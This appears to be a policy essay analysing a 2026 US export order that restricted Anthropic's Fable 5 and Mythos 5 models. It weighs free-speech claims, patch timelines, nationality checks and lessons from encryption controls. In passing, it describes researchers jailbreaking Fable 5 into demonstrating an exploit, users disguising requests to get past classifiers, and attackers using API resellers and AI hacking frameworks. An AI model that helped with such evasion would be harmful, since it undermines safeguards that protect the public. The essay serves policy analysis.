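Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not strike down the export licensing rules. It said that courts must also weigh what code does when a computer runs it, and it sent the case back because the rules had changed.

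Both men wanted to publish code for others to read. A Fable 5 customer never sees the model's code, and its weights are billions of numbers that no one can read as an argument. *Junger* therefore gives some support to a developer that wants to publish its weights, but less to one that sells the model's answers.

A model's answers are words, and Americans have a right to receive information as well as to give it. The Supreme Court recognised this right in 1965, in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, when it struck down a law that made people ask the post office for communist mail from abroad. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage of the case to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

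The best plaintiff for a First Amendment challenge would be an American who lost access to Fable 5 in June, or a foreign national living in the United States. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights. The government would reply that its order was aimed at hacking, not at any message, and that Anthropic had decided to cut off Americans. Courts give the government more room to regulate what something does than what someone says. But an order that stops people from drafting letters so that others can't write exploits restricts far more than it needs to. The free speech case would be much weaker for Mythos 5, which had a few hundred vetted customers who wanted it mostly for security work.

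### The defence of speed and secrecy

The government would probably argue that a court should not second-guess its judgment in an emergency. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports a senior White House official's statement that officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them before they turned to export controls. Judges generally defer to the executive's predictions about national security, so this defence would be hard to overcome in the first few days of an order. It would weaken over the following weeks, as officials had time to write down their reasons.

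The need for speed is a weak argument against a statute. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act at once and without notice if he explained in writing why notice was impossible. Existing law also offers a public route. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce could define the worrying abilities in technical terms and publish a control in a holding category of its list for items that need quick treatment, so developers would know which abilities were controlled.

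The reasons for keeping test details secret do not apply to the letter itself, which did not even explain how foreign military intelligence would use the models. De Mooy notes that Commerce has for decades published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that trigger controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

Informal requests, such as the one in September concerning UK AISI, are even harder to challenge, because a court needs an order or some proof of coercion. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for officials to restrict a model, and its wording is broad enough to cover some informal pressure. But it applies only when officials act because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In September they gave a different reason, that American systems should be secure first, so the bill as written would allow them to keep making that request.

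## Does a head start make infrastructure safer?

Officials who want American systems secured first assume that a period of exclusive access lets defenders repair enough flaws to make those systems meaningfully safer. Each repair takes several steps, from finding and confirming the flaw to installing the patch. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but organisations are taking longer to install the patches.

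### How long a repair takes

Anthropic reported in May that most Glasswing partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month of getting Mythos Preview. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

Confirming the flaws is slower because people still do most of it. Six outside security firms reproduce flaws that Anthropic's models find in open-source code, judge their severity and write reports for the maintainers. By 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 possible flaws, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). They confirmed 94% of these, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix.

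Claude's severity ratings are less reliable. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, compared Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that highly. Maintainers who trusted Claude's ratings could work on less serious flaws much of the time.

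Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. It gave that figure six weeks into the project, when maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws, so the average presumably leaves out flaws that take longer to patch.

How quickly a patch then reaches users depends on the software. A browser such as Firefox updates itself, but an encryption library sits inside other companies' products, and each company has to include the patched version in its own update.

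Patches take weeks to install on ordinary office systems, and the process has been getting slower. CISA keeps a catalogue of security flaws that attackers are known to have used. The more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's yearly data breach report fully fixed 26% of the critical flaws in that catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

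The security company Qualys, which supplied some of Verizon's data, counts each flaw on each machine separately. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of these cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. About 9% stayed open with no repair expected. The median repair time for a single case stayed at 9 days, presumably because a company has to fix every affected machine before it has fully patched a flaw.

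Abbasi blames the rising number of cases, which grew 7.7-fold in four years, and thinks defenders are working as hard as ever. Qualys sells tools for automating repairs, so it has a commercial interest in that diagnosis. If the diagnosis is right, though, a model that finds thousands of new flaws will also add to the backlog of repairs, and some of the repairs it prompts will delay others.

Industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations and water plants, are harder to patch. Operators install updates during planned maintenance, because a restart at the wrong moment can stop the plant. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 34% of industrial teams applied supplier-approved patches on a set schedule. Dragos, an industrial security company, also found that 26% of the warnings about industrial flaws in 2025 came with no patch or other way to reduce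 the risk.

Nobody appears to have published a median patching time for industrial systems comparable to Verizon's. The nearest figure is for recovery from attacks, when the pressure to act is greatest. Almost one in five industrial incidents took more than a month to fix, according to a survey of over 330 professionals by the SANS Institute (2025).

An unpatched controller is less exposed if attackers can't reach it. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports, citing Dragos's research, that many attackers get in through office systems or remote-access equipment close to a plant's network. A utility that patches its internet-facing equipment within days may therefore protect turbines it can't update until spring.

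### How soon attackers use new flaws

Attackers are getting faster too. VulnCheck identified 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

Many attacks come before the median patching time of 43 days, even though the median time to exploitation is 80 days. Attackers used 23% of the 495 flaws on or before the day of publication and about 200 newly published flaws within 31 days. They also need only one unpatched machine to get into a network.

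A head start could help most with flaws that attackers would otherwise find first. Installing patches quickly can't prevent an attack that comes before the patch exists, but a defender with a better model might find the flaw months earlier. For flaws that are already public, installing the patch matters more than access to a new model.

Garrity found no surge in early exploitation up to June. Attackers used about as many flaws within 31 days as in 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI help, attackers had used 14, about the usual proportion. By then, 126 flaws found through Glasswing had been published, and attackers were known to have used one, in the publishing software Ghost.

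Garrity concludes that the evidence so far doesn't justify the hype. Supporters of a head start could reply that attackers used few of the flaws because defenders fixed them first. But the data are also consistent with attackers never using most flaws, whoever finds them. Few attackers had a model like Mythos Preview in those months, so the figures are also a weak basis for predicting what happens once more attackers have one.

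### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that operators patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *h* days. The share still vulnerable *W* days after the patch appears is then 2<sup>−W/h</sup>. The table shows this share for 30 and 90 days, the periods in the executive order and its May draft.

| Halving time *h* | Basis | Still open after 30 days | Still open after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
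| 18.5 days | Matches Qualys's figure of 35% open at day 28 | 32% | 3% |
| 32 days | Verizon's median for 2024 | 52% | 14% |
| 43 days | Verizon's median for 2025 | 62% | 23% |
| 180 days | Assumption for industrial systems, not a measurement | 89% | 71% |

With the 2025 median, about 620 of every 1,000 hospitals running the same faulty program would still be open to attack after a month. Under the assumed industrial figure, half the plants have a suitable maintenance stop within six months, and the other half wait longer.

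Even the first three rows probably understate the share of systems still unpatched. In the formula, that share shrinks towards zero, but Qualys found 9% with no fix expected. If 9% of systems never get the patch, the first row becomes about 33% after 30 days and 11% after 90. Verizon's medians probably cover only the flaws that organisations fixed, which would make the true halving times longer.

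The example also counts from the day the patch appears, while a head start begins when defenders receive the model. If they find a flaw on the first day and take two weeks to write the patch, a 30-day head start leaves 16 days to install it. If the number of unpatched systems halves every 43 days, 77% are still unpatched when the head start ends. An 18-day head start, the length of the June order, would leave four days for installation and 94% of systems unpatched.

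The safety gained from a head start stops growing once attackers obtain an equally capable model. Suppose the government sets a 90-day limit and a rival releases such a model on day 30. Attackers then find 62% of systems unpatched, because the patching due over the next 60 days hasn't happened yet. Defenders would do that patching with or without the limit, so for those 60 days the limit only shuts out honest foreign users.

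Faster patching can achieve as much as a longer limit. Cutting the time it takes to patch half of open vulnerabilities from 43 days to 18.5 reduces the share still open after 30 days from 62% to 32%. To get the same result at the old speed, the government would have to extend the head start to about 70 days, and this would work only if no rival caught up in the meantime.

### What early access has produced

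The most detailed public record covers open-source software. On 22 May, Anthropic's dashboard listed 1,596 flaws of all severities reported to maintainers, 97 of them patched, according to figures preserved by Openwall (2026). By 2 November, the totals were 5,087 reported and 629 patched. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23.

Maintainers had less time to fix the flaws reported later, but even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those earlier flaws would have gone more than five months without a known patch. The true share could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release quietly and has since withdrawn some reports as duplicates.

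Outsiders can't fully check these totals. After an update in late August, Garrity found that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while Anthropic's own detailed list had 202. He still considers AI tools very useful for finding flaws, but he criticizes the record-keeping and how few of the findings had reached anyone who could act on them.

Companies that fix their own code have done much better at patching flaws. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws in Firefox, and one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

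Those Claude Security customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on public sale. Their experience suggests that software makers can fix flaws within weeks of getting access to AI. But it is a poor argument for exclusive access, because any attacker could use the same model.

There is little public evidence from banks. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped one partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This was useful, but it did not involve repairing the bank's software, so it is weak evidence that the payment system is harder to break into.

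The government has been nearly as vague about its own systems. By July, a CISA team was using Mythos to scan federal source code, according to *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* (Tarre, 2026). CPO Magazine reported that unnamed insiders spoke of a "large number" of flaws. Nobody has disclosed how many there were, how serious they were or whether anyone had fixed them.

Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, a US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the NSA had been using the model in an authorised test of internal networks. Such a test can show the agency what needs repair,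 but there is no public evidence of how much the NSA then repaired.

### The clearinghouse and the three-day rule

Executive Order 14409 tried to speed up the later steps as well, through the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. It gave the Treasury 30 days to set up the clearinghouse with CISA, the NSA, AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse has to check and rank flaws, keep organisations from unknowingly scanning the same software, and coordinate the distribution of patches.

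The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late. It can coordinate repairs but can't order companies to make them, and at the launch officials had not said which agency would run it day to day (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). In August, CISA and the Treasury added a reporting tool that identifies duplicates and helps validate flaws (Jamison, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026).

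Removing duplicates is worthwhile because maintainers are short of time, and Anthropic found many duplicates among its own reports. But analysts were already asking whether Gold Eagle could get flaws fixed (Hsiao 2026, *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap*). Experts thought the government had promised too much, but that the program could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). The government appears not to have published a count of flaws fixed through Gold Eagle.

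A CISA directive has more force but covers only federal civilian agencies. On 10 June, CISA (2026) ordered them to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them put off the rest. They have three days to fix exposed flaws that attackers already exploit, can attack automatically and can use to take full control (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*).

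If agencies met that deadline, even a short head start would be enough to fix their worst flaws once patches existed. The directive gave them 180 days to adapt, until about 7 December, so it is too early to judge the results. The directive doesn't bind the private hospitals, banks and utilities that the executive order was also meant to protect.

### Who had the models in June

A head start also helps only if defenders at home have the model, and in 2026 some of the most important ones did not. In April the NSA was using Mythos Preview and the Commerce Department's testing centre was reportedly trying it out, but CISA, the agency that works most directly with civilian infrastructure operators, had no access, according to Axios.

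CISA received Mythos Preview around 10 June. A week later, it still had no clear guidance from the White House on how to use the model, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It was also short-staffed, having lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) reports that the president's budget proposed cutting up to 766 more full-time jobs, though CISA's acting director had told staff the agency planned to hire.

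Two days after CISA got its access, the export order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 for everyone. Defense One, citing two unnamed people, reported that parts of the NSA lost the model. The official who corrected Warner's account said those losing access included the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses. Their permission to use Mythos had come through Project Glasswing.

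The order gave no one in the United States a head start with Mythos 5 between 12 June and 26 June, when the government approved the first American organisations. American defenders lost two weeks of work with the model, but the damage was probably limited because the order didn't cover Mythos Preview and the NSA may have kept older versions.

### What secret repair periods show

Software makers have long used head starts too. By convention, a flaw's details usually stay secret until about 45 days after the patch. This gives developers time to finish the patch, but many users are still exposed when the details become public. If the number of unpatched systems halves every 43 days, 48% of affected systems would still be vulnerable by then.

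One example is Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of most modern processors. Researchers privately told Intel, AMD and Arm about them in mid-2017, and the companies planned to announce them on 9 January 2018. Outsiders worked out much about the flaws from changes to the Linux kernel, and the companies disclosed them on 3 January.

The flaws had stayed secret for about seven months, and no attacks using them had come to light. The head start gave large cloud companies and makers of operating systems time to prepare, but many smaller cloud companies and American cybersecurity officials learned of the flaws only when the public did. Even with the head start, Intel soon had to tell customers to stop installing some of its first fixes because they made computers restart unexpectedly.

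The case is encouraging for a head start in one respect, since a fairly large group kept a serious secret for months. But Intel and its partners were hiding particular flaws, which few others had the skill to find. The 2026 limits only restrict access to a tool for finding flaws, so anyone with another good tool can still find them.

Others are already independently finding some of the same flaws as Anthropic. Garrity counted 18 flaws on Anthropic's list that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. According to VulnCheck, the company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. These discoveries led to fixes, but an attacker could have made them too. The risk grows the longer a confirmed flaw goes unreported, and Anthropic admits that it has many such flaws.

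### Data that would settle the question

Researchers would need to track the same flaws from discovery until the patches are installed. Anthropic's public list will give the dates each flaw was discovered and repaired, once the secrecy period ends, but not when a hospital or power company installed the patch. Internet scans could show how many exposed machines still run the old version, but they miss most industrial equipment, so operators would have to report those installation dates.

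A comparison group would help even more. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, the White House kept roughly 70 companies from getting Mythos Preview in April. If those companies are willing, researchers could compare how many serious flaws they and the existing partners had fixed by June, when Anthropic expanded the program. Anthropic didn't choose its partners at random, so the researchers would have to match companies by size and industry.

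The most useful test of a head start will come after attackers have models as good as Mythos Preview. If they then succeed less often against organisations that had early access, or against software that Glasswing partners repaired, the case for a head start will be much stronger. If they mostly get in through flaws whose patches had been available for months, exclusive access to a new model would have done little to stop them, and the government would do better to focus on getting patches installed.

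## Can a limit by nationality keep the capability from attackers?

Attackers could end a head start early by getting access to the restricted model despite the limit, or by using another model that is good enough for their purposes. A limit by nationality makes the restricted model harder for at least some attackers to reach, but it does not affect what other models can do.

### What a provider has to know about its users

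According to Axios, Lutnick's letter setting out the June order applied both to any location outside the United States and to foreign persons inside it. Under that wording, Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve an American engineer on a work trip to Lisbon as well as a French student in Boston. The company's account of the order, however, mentions only foreign nationals.

To apply both tests, a provider has to know who each user is, their citizenship or residence status, and where they are. Location is the easiest to estimate. A request's internet address gives a rough position, and a payment card gives a billing country. Neither proves where the user is. People can route their traffic through another country, and many do so for ordinary privacy reasons.

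Citizenship is much harder to check. Most online services open an account for anyone with an email address and a payment card. A provider can ask for a photograph of an official document, as banks do, but an ordinary American driving licence doesn't prove citizenship. A foreign passport may not show that the limit applies to its holder. If the order followed the usual deemed export rule, a green-card holder with an Indian passport could keep using the model.

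With business customers, the provider also depends on what employers know about their staff. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, will give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. To sort those users by nationality, Anthropic would need Tata's personnel records. It would also need help from Amazon, Google and Microsoft to check customers who buy its models through their cloud services. And when a company builds a model into its own product, the people using that product may have no account with Anthropic.

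Anthropic could not have gathered all this on the evening of 12 June, though that doesn't prove a reliable check is impossible. Even a reliable check at sign-up would establish only who opened the account, and someone else may be using it six weeks later.

### Four ways to keep people out

| Method | What it stops | Whom it wrongly excludes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking by country | Casual users abroad, and foreign companies that obey the rules | Americans abroad, and foreign defenders | Users can appear to be elsewhere, and foreigners inside the country pass |
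| Checking identity and citizenship | People with invented names, and foreigners who use their own | Harmless foreigners, and citizens who lack the papers or won't hand them over | Attackers borrow or steal identities, or take over accounts after the check |
| Vetting organisations | Anyone without an accountable employer and a good reason for access | Small companies, independent researchers and volunteer maintainers | Insiders misuse access, or someone breaks into an approved organisation |
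| Safeguards on the model | Dangerous requests, whoever makes them | Defenders and scientists whose requests look dangerous | Users disguise requests or find jailbreaks |

Country blocks and citizenship checks work best against people who don't try to evade them. Lutnick's letter was about foreign military intelligence services, which have money, patience and long experience of using front companies and other people's identities. A Portuguese hospital has none of these and would lose access.

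Identity checks make each false account more expensive, give police a record to follow, and let a provider ban a person rather than an email address. A provider gets these benefits whether the customer it checks is Canadian or American, so it doesn't have to turn the Canadian away to get them.

Vetting organisations is more thorough than limiting access by nationality, and officials soon turned to it for Mythos 5 (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Vetting isn't practical for a consumer product like Fable 5, so that model's safeguards matter a great deal.

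Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should get help only with harmless or borderline work, such as routine debugging, and still be some way from a working attack.

The extra caution makes the model less useful to legitimate users. After Anthropic added a further classifier in response to the June order, Fable 5 solved 54.8% of the tasks on a test of software work, about ten percentage points less than at launch, according to *Fable 5 is back* by Mercor, which runs the test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a larger effect on graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93% when a weaker Claude model answered the questions it refused, but 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures.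 The safeguards on biology and other risky subjects probably caused most of those refusals, since the questions weren't about hacking.

### The findings behind the June order

The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave other models the same task. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the same flaws.

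Anthropic named eight models that could produce the exploit demonstration: those three, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. An attacker abroad who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could therefore have done everything in the report with a model that stayed on sale under the order, or with one downloaded from China.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the same Commerce Department that had issued the order, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't attribute to CAISI any view on the comparison between models, however.

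Anthropic had an interest in the result of that comparison. It chose the models, ran the tests and did not publish how many attempts or how much guidance each model needed. Finding the flaws is also a poor measure of skill, because they were already known and some models' training data may have included them.

A more serious limitation is that Anthropic compared only what the technique had brought out of Fable 5, not what the model could do if someone got further past its safeguards. Officials could reasonably have taken one gap as a sign of others. Anthropic replies that the technique reached only into the safety margin, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by the end of June, after thousands of hours of testing. On the public evidence, Anthropic's argument is stronger. Excluding foreigners from Fable 5 denied attackers very little, because they could not get at most of its hacking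 ability anyway.

The comparison is little help in judging Mythos 5, which had no such safeguards on hacking to get around. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as able to find and exploit flaws "more effectively than any other model". The best open-weight models were well behind at that kind of work in the summer. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The leading American models turned an average of 20 of the flaws into exploits that let an attacker run any code, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

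Mythos 5 had an ability worth keeping from attackers, but Anthropic was already keeping it from the public by supplying only vetted partners. The nationality rule also excluded vetted foreign partners, such as a European bank or a government agency. This would have kept the ability from attackers only if they could otherwise have stolen or borrowed access from one of those partners. Officials may have feared this, but they have published no case of it.

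### How far behind the open models are

UK AISI measures the lag by giving an open-weight model and a range of closed models the same hacking tests, finding the closed model with the most similar results, and counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. In December, AISI repeated the exercise for Moonshot's next model on three new networks with stronger defences (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

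| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Kind of test | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | New simulated networks | 4 months to release, 5 to open weights |

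All of these open-weight models are Chinese, so the table also roughly shows how far China trails the United States. The lag in hacking looks similar to the lag in general ability, which the AI Security Institute had earlier estimated at four to eight months using outside data. In August, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* described open models as only a few months behind overall.

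In July it was unclear whether the pattern would continue. UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring, and tests of Kimi K3 that month gave reason for doubt. On the institute's 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that those American models averaged 76.2% on the exploit test, compared with 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier.

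Tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro resolved much of that doubt within months. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the whole attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, and neither broke into the institute's hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had. Still, anyone can now download a model roughly as good at these attacks as the one the government restricted in June. Kimi refused none of the institute's hacking tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

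### The longest useful limit

If these estimates hold, a limit on a new model can deny attackers its abilities for about four to seven months after release. The lag is therefore a strong objection to keeping a limit in place longer than that, but not to a short one such as the June order, which lasted 18 days. By December, attackers who wanted a model similar to Mythos 5 could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so keeping foreign organisations away from Mythos 5 would mostly have kept it from defenders.

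The useful period may be longer for writing exploits. A simulated network contains weaknesses for the model to use, so getting through one doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro can attack a heavily defended browser as well as Mythos 5 can. The period is probably shorter against the Chinese state. Most attackers had to wait for Moonshot to release the model in October or publish the weights in November, but a Chinese intelligence service could presumably have asked the company for it earlier.

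Supporters of limits can answer that each new American model restarts the delay. A series of limits would never keep attackers out permanently, but it could keep them one generation behind. Martin says Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects today's best closed models to have open-weight equivalents in 2027. Defenders who have the newest model until then can use the time to repair their systems, if they work quickly enough.

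A limit might also lengthen the lag by making distillation harder. If Chinese developers train their models partly on American models' answers, losing access would slow them down. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* noted that American officials complained more loudly about distillation in the summer. But a company that secretly distils a rival's model is unlikely to give its real name and address, so a limit on foreigners would again depend on finding out who is behind each account.

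The August framework does nothing about open models. Axios reported that the framework's unpublished text rules out restricting these models once developers have released them, and that the framework relies on companies wanting the government's favor. "China doesn't care about that", said a person familiar with the discussions. Officials have considered other measures, including rules on when American companies may host Chinese models. Those might protect the companies from an unsafe product, but criminals in other countries would still have their copies of the models.

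### What attackers were using in autumn 2026

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that attackers were combining widely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks let a model run hacking tools, read the results and try again. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

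Neither of the NCSC's two sources of models, open models and resellers, depends much on the attacker's nationality. Attackers can run an open model on their own computers or rented ones. A reseller passes requests to a hosted model through accounts it controls, so the developer sees the reseller's details instead of the attacker's. Closer checks on customers could catch some resellers, particularly if developers also watch for unusual use. A limit by nationality would mainly encourage resellers to get accounts that look American.

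The attacks were unsophisticated. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses was new and that good basic security would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. AI made the attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. Three weeks earlier, officials had acknowledged that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly found flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

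Critics of the limits can point out that attackers did a great deal of damage without the restricted models. They didn't need Mythos 5 to exploit a forgotten password or an unprotected server. Supporters can read the same reports as a sign that the limits worked. The NCSC didn't see new flaws in the attacks, and it might have if attackers had been using a model that writes exploits for such flaws. Both readings fit the evidence, partly because the NCSC did not name the models that attackers used.

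### Evidence that a limit had worked

Nobody can count the attacks that a limit prevented, so the evidence would have to be indirect. The best opportunity so far to gather it began in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If ordinary criminals start using newly found flaws and difficult exploits over the following months, which they rarely did before, that would suggest they lacked the ability while the best models were restricted. If they keep guessing passwords and attacking old software, the restrictions probably made little difference to them.

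Even a clear rise would not show that nationality rules had helped, because vetting and safeguards were also keeping people out over the same period. Investigators would need to find attackers who could have passed the vetting or got around the safeguards, and whom only the nationality rules stopped.

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have the most useful records, because they know which accounts they have closed for hacking and what the owners declared about themselves. If most owners gave foreign addresses and paid with foreign cards, a limit by nationality would have removed many of these accounts, at least until the owners adapted. It would have removed few if most owners appeared to be American. Prices on the illegal resale market would also be useful evidence. If a restricted model sold there for many times the price of an ordinary one, that would mean attackers wanted it and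 had trouble getting it.

The June order can't supply this evidence. It was short, and Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone, so there was no group of Americans with access to Fable 5 to compare with foreigners without it.

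## What earlier controls on encryption, hacking tools, satellites and chips achieved and cost

Unlike the June order, older export controls lasted for years, long enough for foreign competitors to respond and for researchers to measure some of the costs.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies generally needed a State Department licence to export it. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study Congress requested, identified two main aims. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption, since senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to intercept messages would shrink in the long run. The second was to monitor and influence what companies were developing, which the government could do through licence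 applications. The first aim is close to the case for a head start, because officials knew the controls would only give them more time.

Officials set the limit by key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work to guess as a 40-bit one. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, on quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer could break such a key in about a month, according to Diffie and Landau's *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*. Officials usually licensed stronger encryption for banks and American-controlled companies abroad, so this control also had something like a partner list.

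The limit also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it. Diffie and Landau, who both worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems, explain that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and that encryption works best when engineers build it into a product from the start. Making a second, stronger version for Americans was expensive, and foreign customers could then see that theirs was worse. The June order also affected people in the United States, though for a different reason.

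In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use items. The State Department, which licensed munitions exports, had no deadline for deciding on a licence, while Commerce had 120 days. Commerce also normally had to consider whether foreigners could buy an equivalent product elsewhere, but Clinton's order exempted encryption from that requirement. For two years Commerce let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. Before that period ended, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had broken a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

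Foreign competition made the US limit on encryption exports hard to maintain. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Open-source software made the limit even harder to maintain. If an American company removed the encryption from an open-source operating system before exporting it, programmers abroad could put it back.

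Allied support was also weak. In 1998 the Clinton administration persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, to exempt mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. This implied that members would control anything stronger, but each could decide for itself how to apply the rule. Then Europeans learned more about Echelon, a surveillance network run by English-speaking countries, and concluded that the United States was spying on their companies. According to Diffie and Landau, governments that had disagreed about encryption now agreed that they needed it to protect themselves from American intelligence.

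The White House dropped its opposition to looser encryption controls in September 1999. By then a bill to loosen them had passed five House committees, and Bernstein's court case was still open. From 14 January 2000 companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length. Some limits remained on specialised equipment and on sales to foreign governments, whose communications mattered most to American intelligence. When the European Union ended its controls on trade with close partners that June, the United States removed its licence requirement for the same countries within weeks.

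Diffie and Landau judge that controls on encryption worked for forty of their fifty years. For most of that time, few people outside governments wanted encryption, so there was little for the controls to restrict. The controls collapsed within about ten years after ordinary businesses began to need encryption.

Nobody has a good figure for the sales that American companies lost because of the encryption controls. In the mid-1990s the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer company chief executives, predicted that companies would lose $60 billion in revenue by 2000. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that the controls would cost the economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. Both figures were forecasts, and the first came from companies that wanted the controls lifted. The wide range is unsurprising because encryption is usually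 a small part of a larger product. If a foreign bank rejected a computer system over its weak encryption, an estimator could count the loss as the price of the whole system or only a small part of it.

### The flaws that export-grade encryption left behind

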